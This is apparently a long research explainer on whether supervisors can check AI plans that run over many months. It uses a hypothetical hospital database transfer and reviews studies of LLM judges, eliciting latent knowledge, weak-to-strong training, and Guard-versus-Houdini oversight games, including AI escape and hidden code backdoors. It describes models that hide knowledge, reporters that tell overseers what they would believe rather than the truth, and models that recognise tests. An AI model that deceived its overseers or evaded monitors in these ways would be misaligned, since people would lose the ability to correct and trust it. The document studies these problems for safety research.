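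The best judge overall, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, averaged 70% across seven groups of tasks, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 85% on easy planning tasks with a single request but 69% on hard tasks with several. GPT-5 scored 46% on that hard group, though with 73 pairs this is not clearly different from guessing. But GPT-5 was the most accurate at judging whether an agent should have refused a request, with 85%.

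This is the only study here that reports accuracy by input length. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for judges that read both runs together. But the longest group probably contains few pairs, because even the longest single run had fewer than 30,000 tokens and most were far shorter, with a median of nine turns. Longer runs also tended to come from harder tasks, so length may not have caused the drop.

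In the planning tasks, the main fault was redundant tool use in 54% of the rejected runs and fabrication in only 4%. A judge who rejects a wasteful run has noticed that a better one was possible, which is closest to checking optimality. The scores are therefore weaker evidence about whether a judge would notice that a plan fails or does harm.

The judges' mistakes also matter for long plans. They accepted a repeated failed action as an attempt to recover, and often rewarded unnecessary tool use as a sign of effort. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges tended to favour the run that completed the original plan. A judge that does this would monitor a year-long project poorly, since the hospital is likely to change its requirements before month 12.

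An accurate verdict on a written plan is useful only if the agent follows the plan. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, tested whether agents do, without using judges, by giving them pairs of plans that differed only in which of two pieces of information to look up first. On a group of retail tasks, one model looked up record A first in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first, 0.3% when the plan put record B first, and 84.9% when it had no plan. Switching the plan's priority therefore changed the rate by 90.6 points, while removing the plan that put A first changed it by only 6.0. Someone who measured the plan's influence only by removing it might conclude that the agent ignored it.

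So the agents mostly did follow the instruction. Without one, their behavior depended on details that a supervisor might never consider. In a follow-up experiment, reversing the order of a list of accounts changed how often the agents looked up a particular record first, by 63 to 98 points. If a plan leaves a choice open, something as arbitrary as the order of a list may settle it, and the supervisor will not have approved that choice.

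Following a plan also did not reliably lead to success. Li and colleagues ran agents on 1,080 full tasks with and without plans. Having a plan changed the success rate by −19.4 to +8.3 percentage points, depending on the model and task. The differences on the retail and airline tasks were small enough to be chance. The plans varied only in the order of harmless look-ups, so the study cannot show whether agents would follow a plan's instructions about deleting data or spending money.

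### How long a plan can anyone check?

None of these studies measured a supervisor's checking horizon directly.

| Study | What people or models judged | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | Two plans, before use | Short question-answering tasks | People chose the more helpful plan 52% and 56% of the time |
| Ghosh and colleagues | A plan and its draft | Four to six steps | No question clearly beat having none |
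| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A finished web task | One question per run | People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | New code | One function | People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects |
| Plan-RewardBench | Two finished runs | Median of nine turns | The best judge averaged 70% |

If a hospital wanted its committee to catch 90% of flawed plans, none of these results would be good enough, even at these short lengths. But length may not be the main reason. People missed most of the silent defects inside a single function because they did not think of the right test. Specialists might do much better, and so might newer AI judges, since these studies did not include the strongest models of late 2026. The hospital's plan is also a different kind of test, because Ghosh and colleagues planted wrong, missing or irrelevant steps, not interaction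 flaws.

Which rate the hospital looks at also matters. In the last of the web-agent studies, participants using the new interface were 77% accurate overall but caught only 54% of the wrong answers. If one plan in twenty is flawed, and a supervisor catches 54% of those and approves every sound plan, about 2.4% of the approved plans will be flawed. Checking would then roughly halve the risk, which could be enough for a plan to tidy a mailing list but not for one that ends by erasing the only copy of 400,000 records.

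Researchers could measure a checking horizon by lengthening one flawed plan. They might add sound steps to the hospital's plan, between the replaced log and the check that depends on it. At each length, they would also need a repaired version that keeps the detailed log, so that a supervisor could not do well by rejecting everything. A simulation of the transfer would give the right answer in each case without a year's wait. They would need about 200 judgments of flawed plans at each length to tell a 90% detection rate from an 80% one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24 such judgments for each interface, and Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 in total.

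## Whether the supervisor gains the same foresight

People who miss half the errors in a web search are unlikely to judge a twelve-month plan well on their own. Christiano hopes that an AI model can help them, and that whatever process lets the planner foresee a year ahead can also give that model the same foresight. This symmetry claim is the main reply to Alfour's thought experiment. Christiano explains how it would work in the later part of *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*.

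### One model with two jobs

In his simplest version, a single AI model has two outputs, called heads, that share most of its computation. One head proposes plans and carries them out. The other answers questions about what the plans would do. Both learn from the same record of the world, including the result of every experiment the planning head runs. A person questions the answering head about a plan and then rewards the planning head according to how good the consequences look. The person also scores the answers by asking follow-up questions and comparing each answer with alternatives.

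The hospital's committee could ask, "If we replace the detailed log, how many lost records will the check in month 9 detect?" The head might answer "none". The committee could then ask the head to work through a case with 1,200 lost records. If the committee saw that the totals match anyway, it could give the plan a low reward.

Christiano wanted the answers to be at least as correct as the planner's implicit beliefs, though he did not expect either head to predict consequences perfectly. If neither head predicts that a supplier will go bankrupt, the hospital has a poor forecast, but the planner has no information that the committee couldn't have learned by asking. He expected training to reach this standard because reporting the planner's beliefs is always a possible way to answer, and training would settle on a different way only if that way scored better.

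### Alfour's objections

Alfour doubted that the supervisor would learn what the planner learns by acting. He imagined a model that searches the internet for teaching techniques and tries ten, of which only the last works. Christiano replied that the supervisor sees the same ten attempts and can also learn from them. This is a good answer if the developer shares everything. Christiano noted that his set-up differed on this point from the plan of Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. A hospital that takes advice from another company's model would not have the shared record either.

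Alfour worried more that the planner would become part of a larger system by keeping notes, relying on outside tools, or writing a successor to take over its job. As more of the work happens outside the network, the network's own beliefs matter less, and a head that reported them faithfully could still miss what the whole system was about to do. Christiano thought this argument partly moved the problem elsewhere. If AI is hard to align because it will build another AI that is hard to align, something must still make that second AI hard to align. The supervisor would also be judging the decision to build the successor. But he agreed that a model with even pencil and paper can think in ways the model alone cannot, and that such a system could disempower everyone without representing that fact internally.

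Notes in ordinary language make this less worrying because a supervisor can read them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that prompting a model to think out loud moves more of the relevant computation into text, and that models trained to reason at length can store intermediate results in their written reasoning. Such text is not always trustworthy, because when a model without that training reasons aloud on request, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output.

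Alfour added that these changes could come quickly, because AI systems learn and act much faster than people. Christiano answered that the speed helps both sides, so Alfour needed a reason to expect the problem to grow faster than the ability to deal with it. Alfour agreed, but they ran out of time before he gave one.

### Which gains can a supervisor share?

Lower error rates per step seem easy to share, because a supervisor that runs the improved model will also make fewer mistakes when it works through a plan. A better world model can be shared too, and the supervisor can use it to ask questions the planner had no reason to consider, such as what the month 9 check would show if every record were lost.

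Searching deeper takes more computing power, but a supervisor with much less of it than the planner can still search almost as deep. With ten possible actions per step, a supervisor with a tenth of the planner's budget searches one step less deep. If both consider only three actions per step, the difference is about two steps. The supervisor also only has to examine one plan, so it can spend its whole budget on ways that plan might go wrong.

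Skill that a planner learns from outcome-based reward on long tasks is harder to share with the supervisor. A developer who saw ten flawed one-year plans finish each year would need twenty years to collect the roughly 200 judgments needed to distinguish a 90% detection rate from an 80% one. Accurate simulations can shorten the wait. Recursive forecasting, in which a model learns to predict its own later predictions, might also shorten it.

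The planner and the supervisor both have to wait until a long task finishes to learn from its result, so the wait alone does not favour the planner. But they need to learn different things from that result. Suppose the planner has completed a thousand simulated transfers and earned reward whenever the final check passed. It needs to learn only that replacing the log is followed by reward. The supervisor needs to learn whether the records survived, but the result it sees is "transfer verified" every time. Trained on this data, the supervisor could become very good at predicting that the plan will pass the check and still be unable to tell that the plan loses records. The planner may not know this either if it has acquired only a habit of replacing logs, in which case it has no hidden belief for the supervisor to report.

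Methods that adjust supervision as results come in have a related weakness. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, several weaker overseers score each action the agent might take, and the agent pays a penalty for actions whose scores differ from those of a safe default. A parameter λ sets the size of the penalty and changes after every action:

new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)

Here the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm the user will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. The method provably keeps average loss near or below α in the long run, even if someone chooses the situations to defeat it, and the measured rates in its two tests came close to their targets. But it needs a loss measurement after each action. If the hospital set α at 5% and recorded zero loss until somebody noticed a missing allergy note, λ would fall by 0.05η at each step before then, or by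 η over twenty steps. Supervision would therefore be loosest just before the harm was discovered.

### Knowing an effect and reporting it

Even when the shared model predicts a harmful effect, its answering head may not report it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, named this problem and illustrated it with a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault. It uses a predictor to forecast what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera can also produce a video that looks good.

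To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, a head that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the right answers only for cases they understand, so the developers train the reporter on simple cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones.

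Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. In the hospital's case, a direct translator would warn that nobody will be able to tell which records are missing. A human simulator would say that the transfer will be verified, because that is what the committee would believe.

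Both reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so training questions of that kind cannot distinguish them. Where people are wrong, the human simulator fits the labels better. If the committee labels 10,000 training questions and gets 1% of them wrong, the simulator can match all 10,000 labels and the translator only 9,900. Christiano had told Alfour that training would move away from honest reporting only if something else scored better, and in this case the simulator does.

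The translation itself can also be difficult. A person might think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag", while the predictor might store what is at each point in space. A short program could convert one into the other. But for most of what an AI system represents, nobody knows the conversion. ARC describes learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

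Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formally define the problem using diagrams of what causes what and who can observe it. They show that observing the same data need not lead to the same knowledge. A drone and its operator might both receive readings from the drone's laser distance sensor, but only the drone can work out the shapes of nearby objects from them. The paper also proves that no training based on feedback that depends only on an agent's behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. An agent that gives the answers its evaluators would mark as true performs as well as an honest one, so training that doesn't favour one equally capable agent over another may produce either.

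The theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. Training might still produce an honest agent most of the time. It might also use something besides behaviour, such as the network's internal activations, to favour the direct translator.

Some evidence suggests that models have knowledge that supervisors could extract. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover information about truth from activations without labelled examples. It proposes training a model to answer as evaluators of varying quality would, then asking it to answer as an ideal evaluator would. But none of the training data comes from an ideal evaluator, so this method also relies on the model extending a pattern beyond the cases people can check.

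*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling what evaluators believe an AI system did, which may be mistaken, and interpreting their feedback in light of those beliefs. If the committee approved the hospital's plan because it believed the check would find missing records, its approval is evidence that it wants the records kept, not that it likes daily summaries. The method requires a good model of the committee's beliefs, and the paper offers only a preliminary way to get one, from the internal representations of a large AI model.

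Researchers also test ways to extract knowledge from models trained to hide it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduces three families of models with secrets, and finds that an auditor uncovers the secrets more often with extraction methods, some of which examine the model's internals. Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to report security flaws they found in code, but to withhold them when they thought the overseer did not know the answer. The strongest version resisted extraction much better than earlier test models and kept its ability to find the flaws. Researchers can score each method in such tests because they know what the model is hiding, but the hospital's committee would not know to ask about the log.

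### What weak supervisors can draw out of strong models

A strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's answers can outperform that supervisor, so training on mistakes does not always reproduce them. In 2023, OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns trained a strong model only on the answers of a weaker one, an arrangement called weak-to-strong generalisation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises their main finding that a GPT-4-level model supervised by a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. For example, if the weak model scored 60% and the strong model would score 90% when trained on correct answers, a score of 75% after weak supervision would recover half the gap.

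This could happen because the supervisor mostly indicates which task to do, and the strong model already knows how to do it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a theory along these lines, in which weak supervision draws out features that the strong model learned in its earlier training. Assuming that those features exist is demanding for long plans, since the small models that Men and colleagues trained only on short tasks completed no long ones. A weak supervisor may be able to draw out foresight that a model already has, but this doesn't suggest that it can create foresight the model lacks.

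More supervision can also make matters worse. The *Active-Bottleneck* paper reports that in large studies of language models, adding more examples labelled by the weaker model eventually wiped out the gain, even when the student was much larger. One would expect this if a student with enough examples learns the teacher's mistakes along with the task, as a human simulator does.

### Oversight as the capability gap grows

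Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a supervisor's success changes as the system it oversees becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to prevent something and a Houdini, usually a more capable model, tries to get past it. They scored each model in both roles with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

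p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The researchers measured general ability separately, using each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat up to some level of general ability, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again once a model plays perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern.

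| Game | What the Guard does | As general ability rises | Predicted Guard success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side of an argument | Guards improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Finds a fault hidden in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
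| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so the last column is less encouraging for Debate than it may look. The figures are also projections from fitted lines. In the Backdoor Code games that the models actually played, even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than half the time against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their hidden faults worked, and working faults written by stronger models were no harder to detect.

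The symmetry claim depends partly on how much each side gains from greater general ability. In three of the four games, the Guard gained more than the Houdini, as Christiano would hope. But a Guard that starts far enough behind can still lose most games.

Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose that ability helps both roles equally, that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, and that the system to be overseen is 800 points above the first trusted model. Their formula then gives:

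| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Splitting oversight into smaller steps makes each step easier but adds more chances to fail. Without the Guard's initial advantage, the chance of success is about 1% with one step and slightly lower with two. Nesting therefore helps only when the task already favours the supervisor at equal ability. The hospital committee's task probably does not, since a planner can hide an interaction flaw in any pair of steps in the plan.

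None of the four games tests a supervisor's judgment of a long plan. Wargames comes closest. It covers five simulated months, and both sides submit five actions a month to a narrator, another AI model that decides what happens. But the Guard can respond every month instead of approving everything at the start, and the narrator's habits affect the story. For example, a scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma appeared in 12% of the transcripts. Engels and colleagues also prompted the models to behave badly, and they warn that in reality one step of oversight may depend on another in ways that make errors grow or shrink.

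If each round of supervision fails with probability p and any failure is permanent, the chance of keeping control for k rounds is (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for a planner that makes independent mistakes. At a failure rate of 5% per round, the supervisor has about an even chance of keeping control for 13 rounds.

### The cost of checking and shared blind spots

A supervisor with the same abilities as the planner still needs time to use them. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* reports that Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, described a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model wrote roughly 100 million tokens of reasoning in one attempt. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to read it. An AI supervisor could read it in 3,125 pieces of 32,000 tokens each. But a flaw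 caused by two distant passages interacting would not show in either piece alone, and checking every pair of pieces would take about 4.9 million comparisons.

Other features of AI work make checking easier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI systems produce detailed logs and written reasoning, and that developers can monitor them continuously, which few people would accept for themselves. AI overseers may also be cheaper or more effective than human ones, and more capable systems might make fewer errors.

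A supervisor that uses the planner's own model will tend to make the same mistakes as the planner. Repairing nine in ten errors let the planner with a 1% error rate reach 693 steps at even odds. Suppose instead that half of the planner's errors come from false beliefs that the supervisor shares, and that the supervisor catches none of those but still repairs nine in ten of the rest. The remaining error rate is then 0.55%, and the plan length drops to about 126 steps.

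Search makes this worse, because the supervisor will also overrate any draft that the planner chose because of an error in their shared world model. A supervisor built from a different model is more likely to detect the error, but it lacks some of the information the planner has. Developers therefore have to trade off shared foresight against independence, and no experiment described here measures how much of each a supervisor of long plans needs.

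### How present oversight may erode

The symmetry claim depends on the supervisor continuing to have access to what the planner computes. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined whether supervisors will keep that access in *Loss of Oversight*, a study published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, and reviewed the literature. They conclude that current oversight relies on properties of today's AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers act, and that newer methods are not mature enough to replace it. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four places where supervisors can look: a model's activations, its written reasoning, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. The study identifies more than twenty ways these could become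 less useful.

Models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, so good test results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use. Jordan Taylor, the study's lead author, summarises present oversight as "Not great, not terrible". He thinks that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave, but that faults a model is unaware of are much harder to find. The hospital planner's learned habit of replacing logs would be such a fault.

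The experts disagreed about several points that bear on long plans:

- **Reasoning without text.** Developers may move to designs that let a model reason entirely in its internal state. The experts disagreed about whether these will replace models that write their reasoning down. If they do, a supervisor will lose the notes that partly answer Alfour's worry about larger systems.
- **Concepts people do not have.** They also disagreed about how far models will come to use non-human concepts, and how much this matters. A direct translator can only report what it can put into human terms.
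- **Watching actions.** Some thought that monitoring actions, with safeguards that block or undo suspicious ones, could be enough to prevent harm. This works best where harmful actions look harmful, and replacing a log does not.
- **Staged temptations.** Researchers build scenarios meant to tempt a model into misbehaving. The experts disputed how much the results show about its behaviour elsewhere.
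- **Training for honesty.** They were divided on whether models trained to be honest or transparent will remain so outside training. A reporter trained only on easy questions raises the same doubt.

The study reaches its gloomy conclusion even though it is about an easier problem than scalable oversight. Taylor notes that it covers whether people can audit, monitor and investigate AI systems, not whether their methods are good enough to train superhuman ones, and its ratings of likelihood and severity cover only the period before AI systems fully automate AI research. The study also relies on forecasts from a small group of 25 experts, not on measurements.

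Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers state which properties their safety claims depend on, measure them repeatedly, and predict how long they will last. They also advise keeping the most informative sources of evidence out of training, and choosing sources that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons. For the hospital, this would mean retesting its AI adviser on known flaws after each update to the planner, and keeping a record of the transfer that neither the adviser nor the planner writes.

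## Checking a plan part by part and stage by stage

A supervisor who cannot judge a twelve-month plan may still be able to judge two months of it. The supervisor can divide the plan into parts and check each one before any work starts, or approve the first stage, look at the result and then decide about the next. Neither approach requires anyone to foresee the whole year, but both can miss a fault in how two parts or stages fit together.

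### Contracts between the parts

A supervisor can check a plan in parts only if the planner writes down, for each part, what must be true before it starts (the precondition), what will be true when it ends (the promised result), and what else it may change along the way (a limit on side effects). Programmers call such a description a contract or an interface.

The supervisor can then check the parts and the connections between them separately. To check a part, the supervisor asks whether it will deliver its result and stay within its limit if its precondition holds. To check a connection, the supervisor asks whether something earlier in the plan supplies a part's precondition and whether any part in between undoes it.

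The computer scientist Tony Hoare set out the basic rule in 1969, for programs. If part A leads from any situation where P holds to one where Q holds, and part B leads from Q to R, then A followed by B leads from P to R. Applied repeatedly, the rule makes a whole plan sound when four things are true:

1. The situation at the start meets the preconditions that no part supplies.
2. Each part, given its precondition, delivers its promised result and stays within its limit.
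3. An earlier part supplies every other precondition, and no part in between may undo it.
4. The results that still hold at the end amount to the goal, and the permitted side effects include nothing the supervisor would refuse.

Without contracts, the supervisor has to look for interaction flaws among all the combinations of steps, and these multiply quickly:

| Steps in the plan | Single steps | Pairs | Triples |
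|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

Checking each step of a 50-step plan takes about four hours at five minutes a check. Checking every pair of steps takes 102 hours, and checking every triple takes 1,633 hours, or 41 working weeks. A reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of sound combinations would raise about 12 false alarms on the pairs and 196 on the triples. The supervisor could give this work to AI assistants, but then somebody would have to check the assistants' work.

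Contracts make each of the 1,225 pairs easy to check, though they don't reduce the number of pairs. A computer can compare the list of things one part may change with the list of things another part needs. A person no longer has to imagine how two steps might interfere, but someone still has to make sure the lists are complete.

Some side effects add up even when every part stays within its limit. If each of 50 parts carries a 1% risk of taking the clinics' computers offline, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one outage is 39%. The supervisor therefore has to set a limit for the whole plan and divide it among the parts.

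### What a contract would have caught at the hospital

The hospital's planner gave a reason for each step but no contracts. These might have looked like this:

| Part | Needs | Promises | May also change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2: simplify the log | Nothing | Faster copying | What the log holds about each record |
| Months 3–8: copy the records | A running new database and a working log | Every record is in the new database | The load on the old database |
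| Month 9: verify the transfer | A log entry for each record that left and each that arrived | A list of any missing records | Nothing |
| Months 10–12: move staff, erase the old database | Every record is in the new database | One database in use | The old database ceases to exist |

The table now shows that month 9 needs entries that month 2 may remove. A computer could find this flaw without any information about lost records.

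But the planner writes the contracts, and it could write weaker ones. Suppose it says that month 9 needs only a daily total. The check between months 2 and 9 now passes, but month 9 itself is faulty, and a reviewer can ask how a total could yield a list of missing records. If the planner also changes month 9's promise to "the totals match", month 9 can keep that promise but no longer supplies what the erasing step needs. If the planner then writes that erasing needs only a "verified" transfer, all the contracts fit together and the hospital still loses its records.

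Each weakening moves the fault towards the end of the plan, where the committee can stop it. The committee itself should write the goal and the precondition for erasing the old database, stating both in terms of records rather than checks, and let the planner fill in the rest. A planner that also chooses how to divide the plan has more ways to hide an error. Researchers have studied these mainly in debates between AI systems.

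### What people lose when they check summaries

OpenAI ran an early large test of judging work in parts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 that could read only 2,048 tokens at a time to summarise whole novels. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of these summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People compared pairs of candidate summaries at each level, and the researchers trained the model on these comparisons.

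The people comparing the summaries had not read the book. If they had needed to, each judgment would have cost over 50 times as much. The model produced plausible summaries of books with hundreds of thousands of words, but its summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of the books. The others often left out important details or missed the broader context.

This is what we would expect if nobody can tell which details matter until later. The model could see summaries of earlier passages but not of later ones, so it could not know that a minor object in chapter 2 would matter in chapter 30. A person who compares summaries at higher levels cannot notice the omission either. Wu and colleagues point out that someone can check a doubtful statement in the final summary by tracing it back to the original text, but a missing fact leaves no statement to trace. A summary of the hospital's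 second month would probably say that the planner simplified a log to speed up copying, and leave out the detail that ruins month 9.

Current models can read a novel in one pass, so they no longer need this method to summarise one. Researchers now divide agents' work by which sub-tasks depend on which, instead of by position in a text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, had one model break a task into a graph of sub-tasks, each with its own specification. Other models then planned and carried out each sub-task, seeing only the results that sub-task depended on. After each batch, the system checked whether the results had broken an assumption behind the remaining sub-tasks. If they had, it revised those sub-tasks.

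The method used up to 82% fewer tokens than others and did well on several tests. But on TravelPlanner, a test in which requirements affect the whole trip, it produced almost no fully correct plans. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it met 60% of the common-sense requirements, but only 0.83% of its plans met all of them. It met 32.5% of the hard constraints, compared with 15% for a standard step-by-step agent, but still only 0.83% of its plans were fully correct. The result shows that a supervisor may learn little about a whole plan from a good average over its parts. It doesn't show that dividing the task made the plans worse, because no method that Li and colleagues tested got more than 2.5% of plans fully right with either model.

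### A theory of supervising in short stretches

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy sets goals and others pursue them, as a route to scalable oversight. Yan and Lipton, in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out conditions under which this succeeds. In their setting, one low-level policy takes a fixed number of steps towards each goal. A task with 20 goals of 20 steps each has 400 steps, but the supervisor can reliably judge only stretches of up to 20.

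A low-level policy earns a rating between 0 and 1 from the supervisor for each of its 20 steps, and a bonus if it ends exactly in the state the goal describes. Yan and Lipton set the bonus to at least twice the length of the whole task, which is 800 points here. The ratings can add at most 20 points, so high ratings can't make up for ending in the wrong state. The bonus works like the promised result in a contract, because it lets the next stretch start where the high-level policy expects.

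Yan and Lipton prove that the shortfalls from the different parts then add up instead of multiplying, and that with enough practice the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. The supervisor only has to rate short stretches. But a supervisor who can only say which of two attempts is better may also have to compare sequences of goals, taking into account how well the low-level policies currently carry them out.

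The theory assumes that some policy can reach every goal with certainty, and that somebody supplies the goals. Yan and Lipton acknowledge that the result is only as good as those goals, though a learner can try several sets and keep the best. The hospital's planner would satisfy these assumptions and still lose the records, because it can certainly reach the goal "Replace the detailed log with a daily summary" and would earn the whole bonus for doing so. The theory also requires that a loss like this lower the ratings of some stretch of the plan, but whoever rates the copying stretch sees nothing wrong.

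### A million steps without a mistake

A planner that gets 0.1% of its steps wrong has an even chance of completing a 693-step plan without an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed a much longer plan with a small model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, the best reasoning models had solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks.

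Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of the model. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and replied with the next move and the position after it. The system asked repeatedly until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins the vote with probability

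1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so a million-step task has about a 0.1% chance of failing. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each step of a longer task needs only slightly more votes. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and their system made no mistakes in the whole solution.

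Voting becomes impractical when each model call has to produce many moves, because two samples rarely agree on a long sequence. If each move has a 0.999 chance of being correct, one paper's formula implies that asking for 1,000 moves per call multiplies the expected cost by about 2.7, and asking for 10,000 multiplies it by about 22,000.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. If they were, an error rate of 0.1% would make the first two votes both wrong on only about one of the million steps. In practice this happened much more often when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. About 10% of the answers over roughly 700 tokens were wrong, and one step needed 18 rounds of votes. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers, which removed some of the shared errors.

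The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no call had to plan ahead. The position of the disks contains all the information the next call needs, which makes it a perfect contract. Each position also has one correct move, so the system can count votes by exact match. In a preliminary test, the researchers also had models divide a task themselves, and reported promising results on multiplying long numbers.

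The hospital's decision in month 2 has none of these advantages, and voting could make it worse. If 70% of the model's answers favour replacing the log, the formula gives a 7% chance that a vote with k = 3 will favour keeping it, compared with 30% for a single answer.

Meyerson and colleagues expect a system of separate, narrow agents to be safer, because developers can confine and audit each one and the agents will find it harder to collude. But an agent that sees only its own step is less able to notice when that step ruins another, so it becomes more important to check how the steps fit together.

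### When agreement is worth less than it looks

Checking in parts also requires a way to combine the verdicts. If ten parts of a plan must all work and each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum, 50%, even if the failures are related.

Combining evidence for a single conclusion is harder. Suppose ten checks all indicate that the hospital's transfer is complete, and each would miss a loss 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten would miss a loss once in ten billion times. But if all ten use the planner's daily summary, and there is a 5% chance that the summary cannot show a loss, the chance that all ten miss one is at least 5%.

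*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this problem could do great harm when AI agents research whether the next generation of AI systems is safe to release. Suppose ten papers each offer evidence that the new system is not secretly pursuing its own aims. Treated as independent, they make a strong case. But if all ten assume the same theory of how such systems behave, the risk is much higher than they suggest. The overall conclusion may then be far too confident even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

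Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to suffer from this more than human research, because agents share weights, training data and habits. Human reviewers also share biases, and AI-written papers may come in larger numbers, with more links between them to miss. Some of these links can't be found by comparing papers two at a time. Suppose someone tosses two coins and writes on a card whether they matched. You can't work out how either coin landed from the card alone, but you can if you also see the other coin. Someone who checked all 1,225 pairs of papers in a set of fifty could miss every such link.

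They argue that existing methods of scalable oversight do not deal with this well. In most of them, recombining the parts is straightforward, as in a logical argument whose conclusion follows if every step holds. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. Experts will also disagree about some of the parts, such as how far an experiment on a deliberately flawed small model applies to a much larger one. Dividing the question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true.

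Reviewers could map which pieces of evidence depend on which, as some engineers already do when they argue that a system is safe. An agent could also choose a few key papers for people to read, although people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent write a few new papers that condense the whole collection. A second agent would then have to predict the original conclusions from these alone, and its accuracy would show how much the new papers had kept. This would leave fewer pieces to combine, but it would not expose an assumption that every original paper shared. More simply, the hospital's committee can ask which sources each of its ten checks uses and count those that share a source as one.

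### Approving one stage at a time

A supervisor can also check a plan in stages, approving one, observing the result and only then approving the next. The supervisor then needs to predict the plan's effects only as far as the next decision point.

The simulation lemma shows roughly how much checking a plan in stages can help. With an error of 1% per step, a supervisor's prediction for a 100-step plan can be off by up to 49.5 points out of 100. If the supervisor sees the true situation every ten steps and predicts again from there, the limit for the whole plan falls to 4.5 points. The limit falls because errors have only ten steps to build up, even though the supervisor's model is no more accurate.

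This works only if the supervisor can see the true situation in time to act on it. The hospital's committee could review the plan every month and find nothing wrong until after the old database was gone.

Irreversible steps remove the supervisor's ability to act. A rule that requires approval before such steps works only if someone recognises them, and replacing the log does not look irreversible the way erasing a database does.

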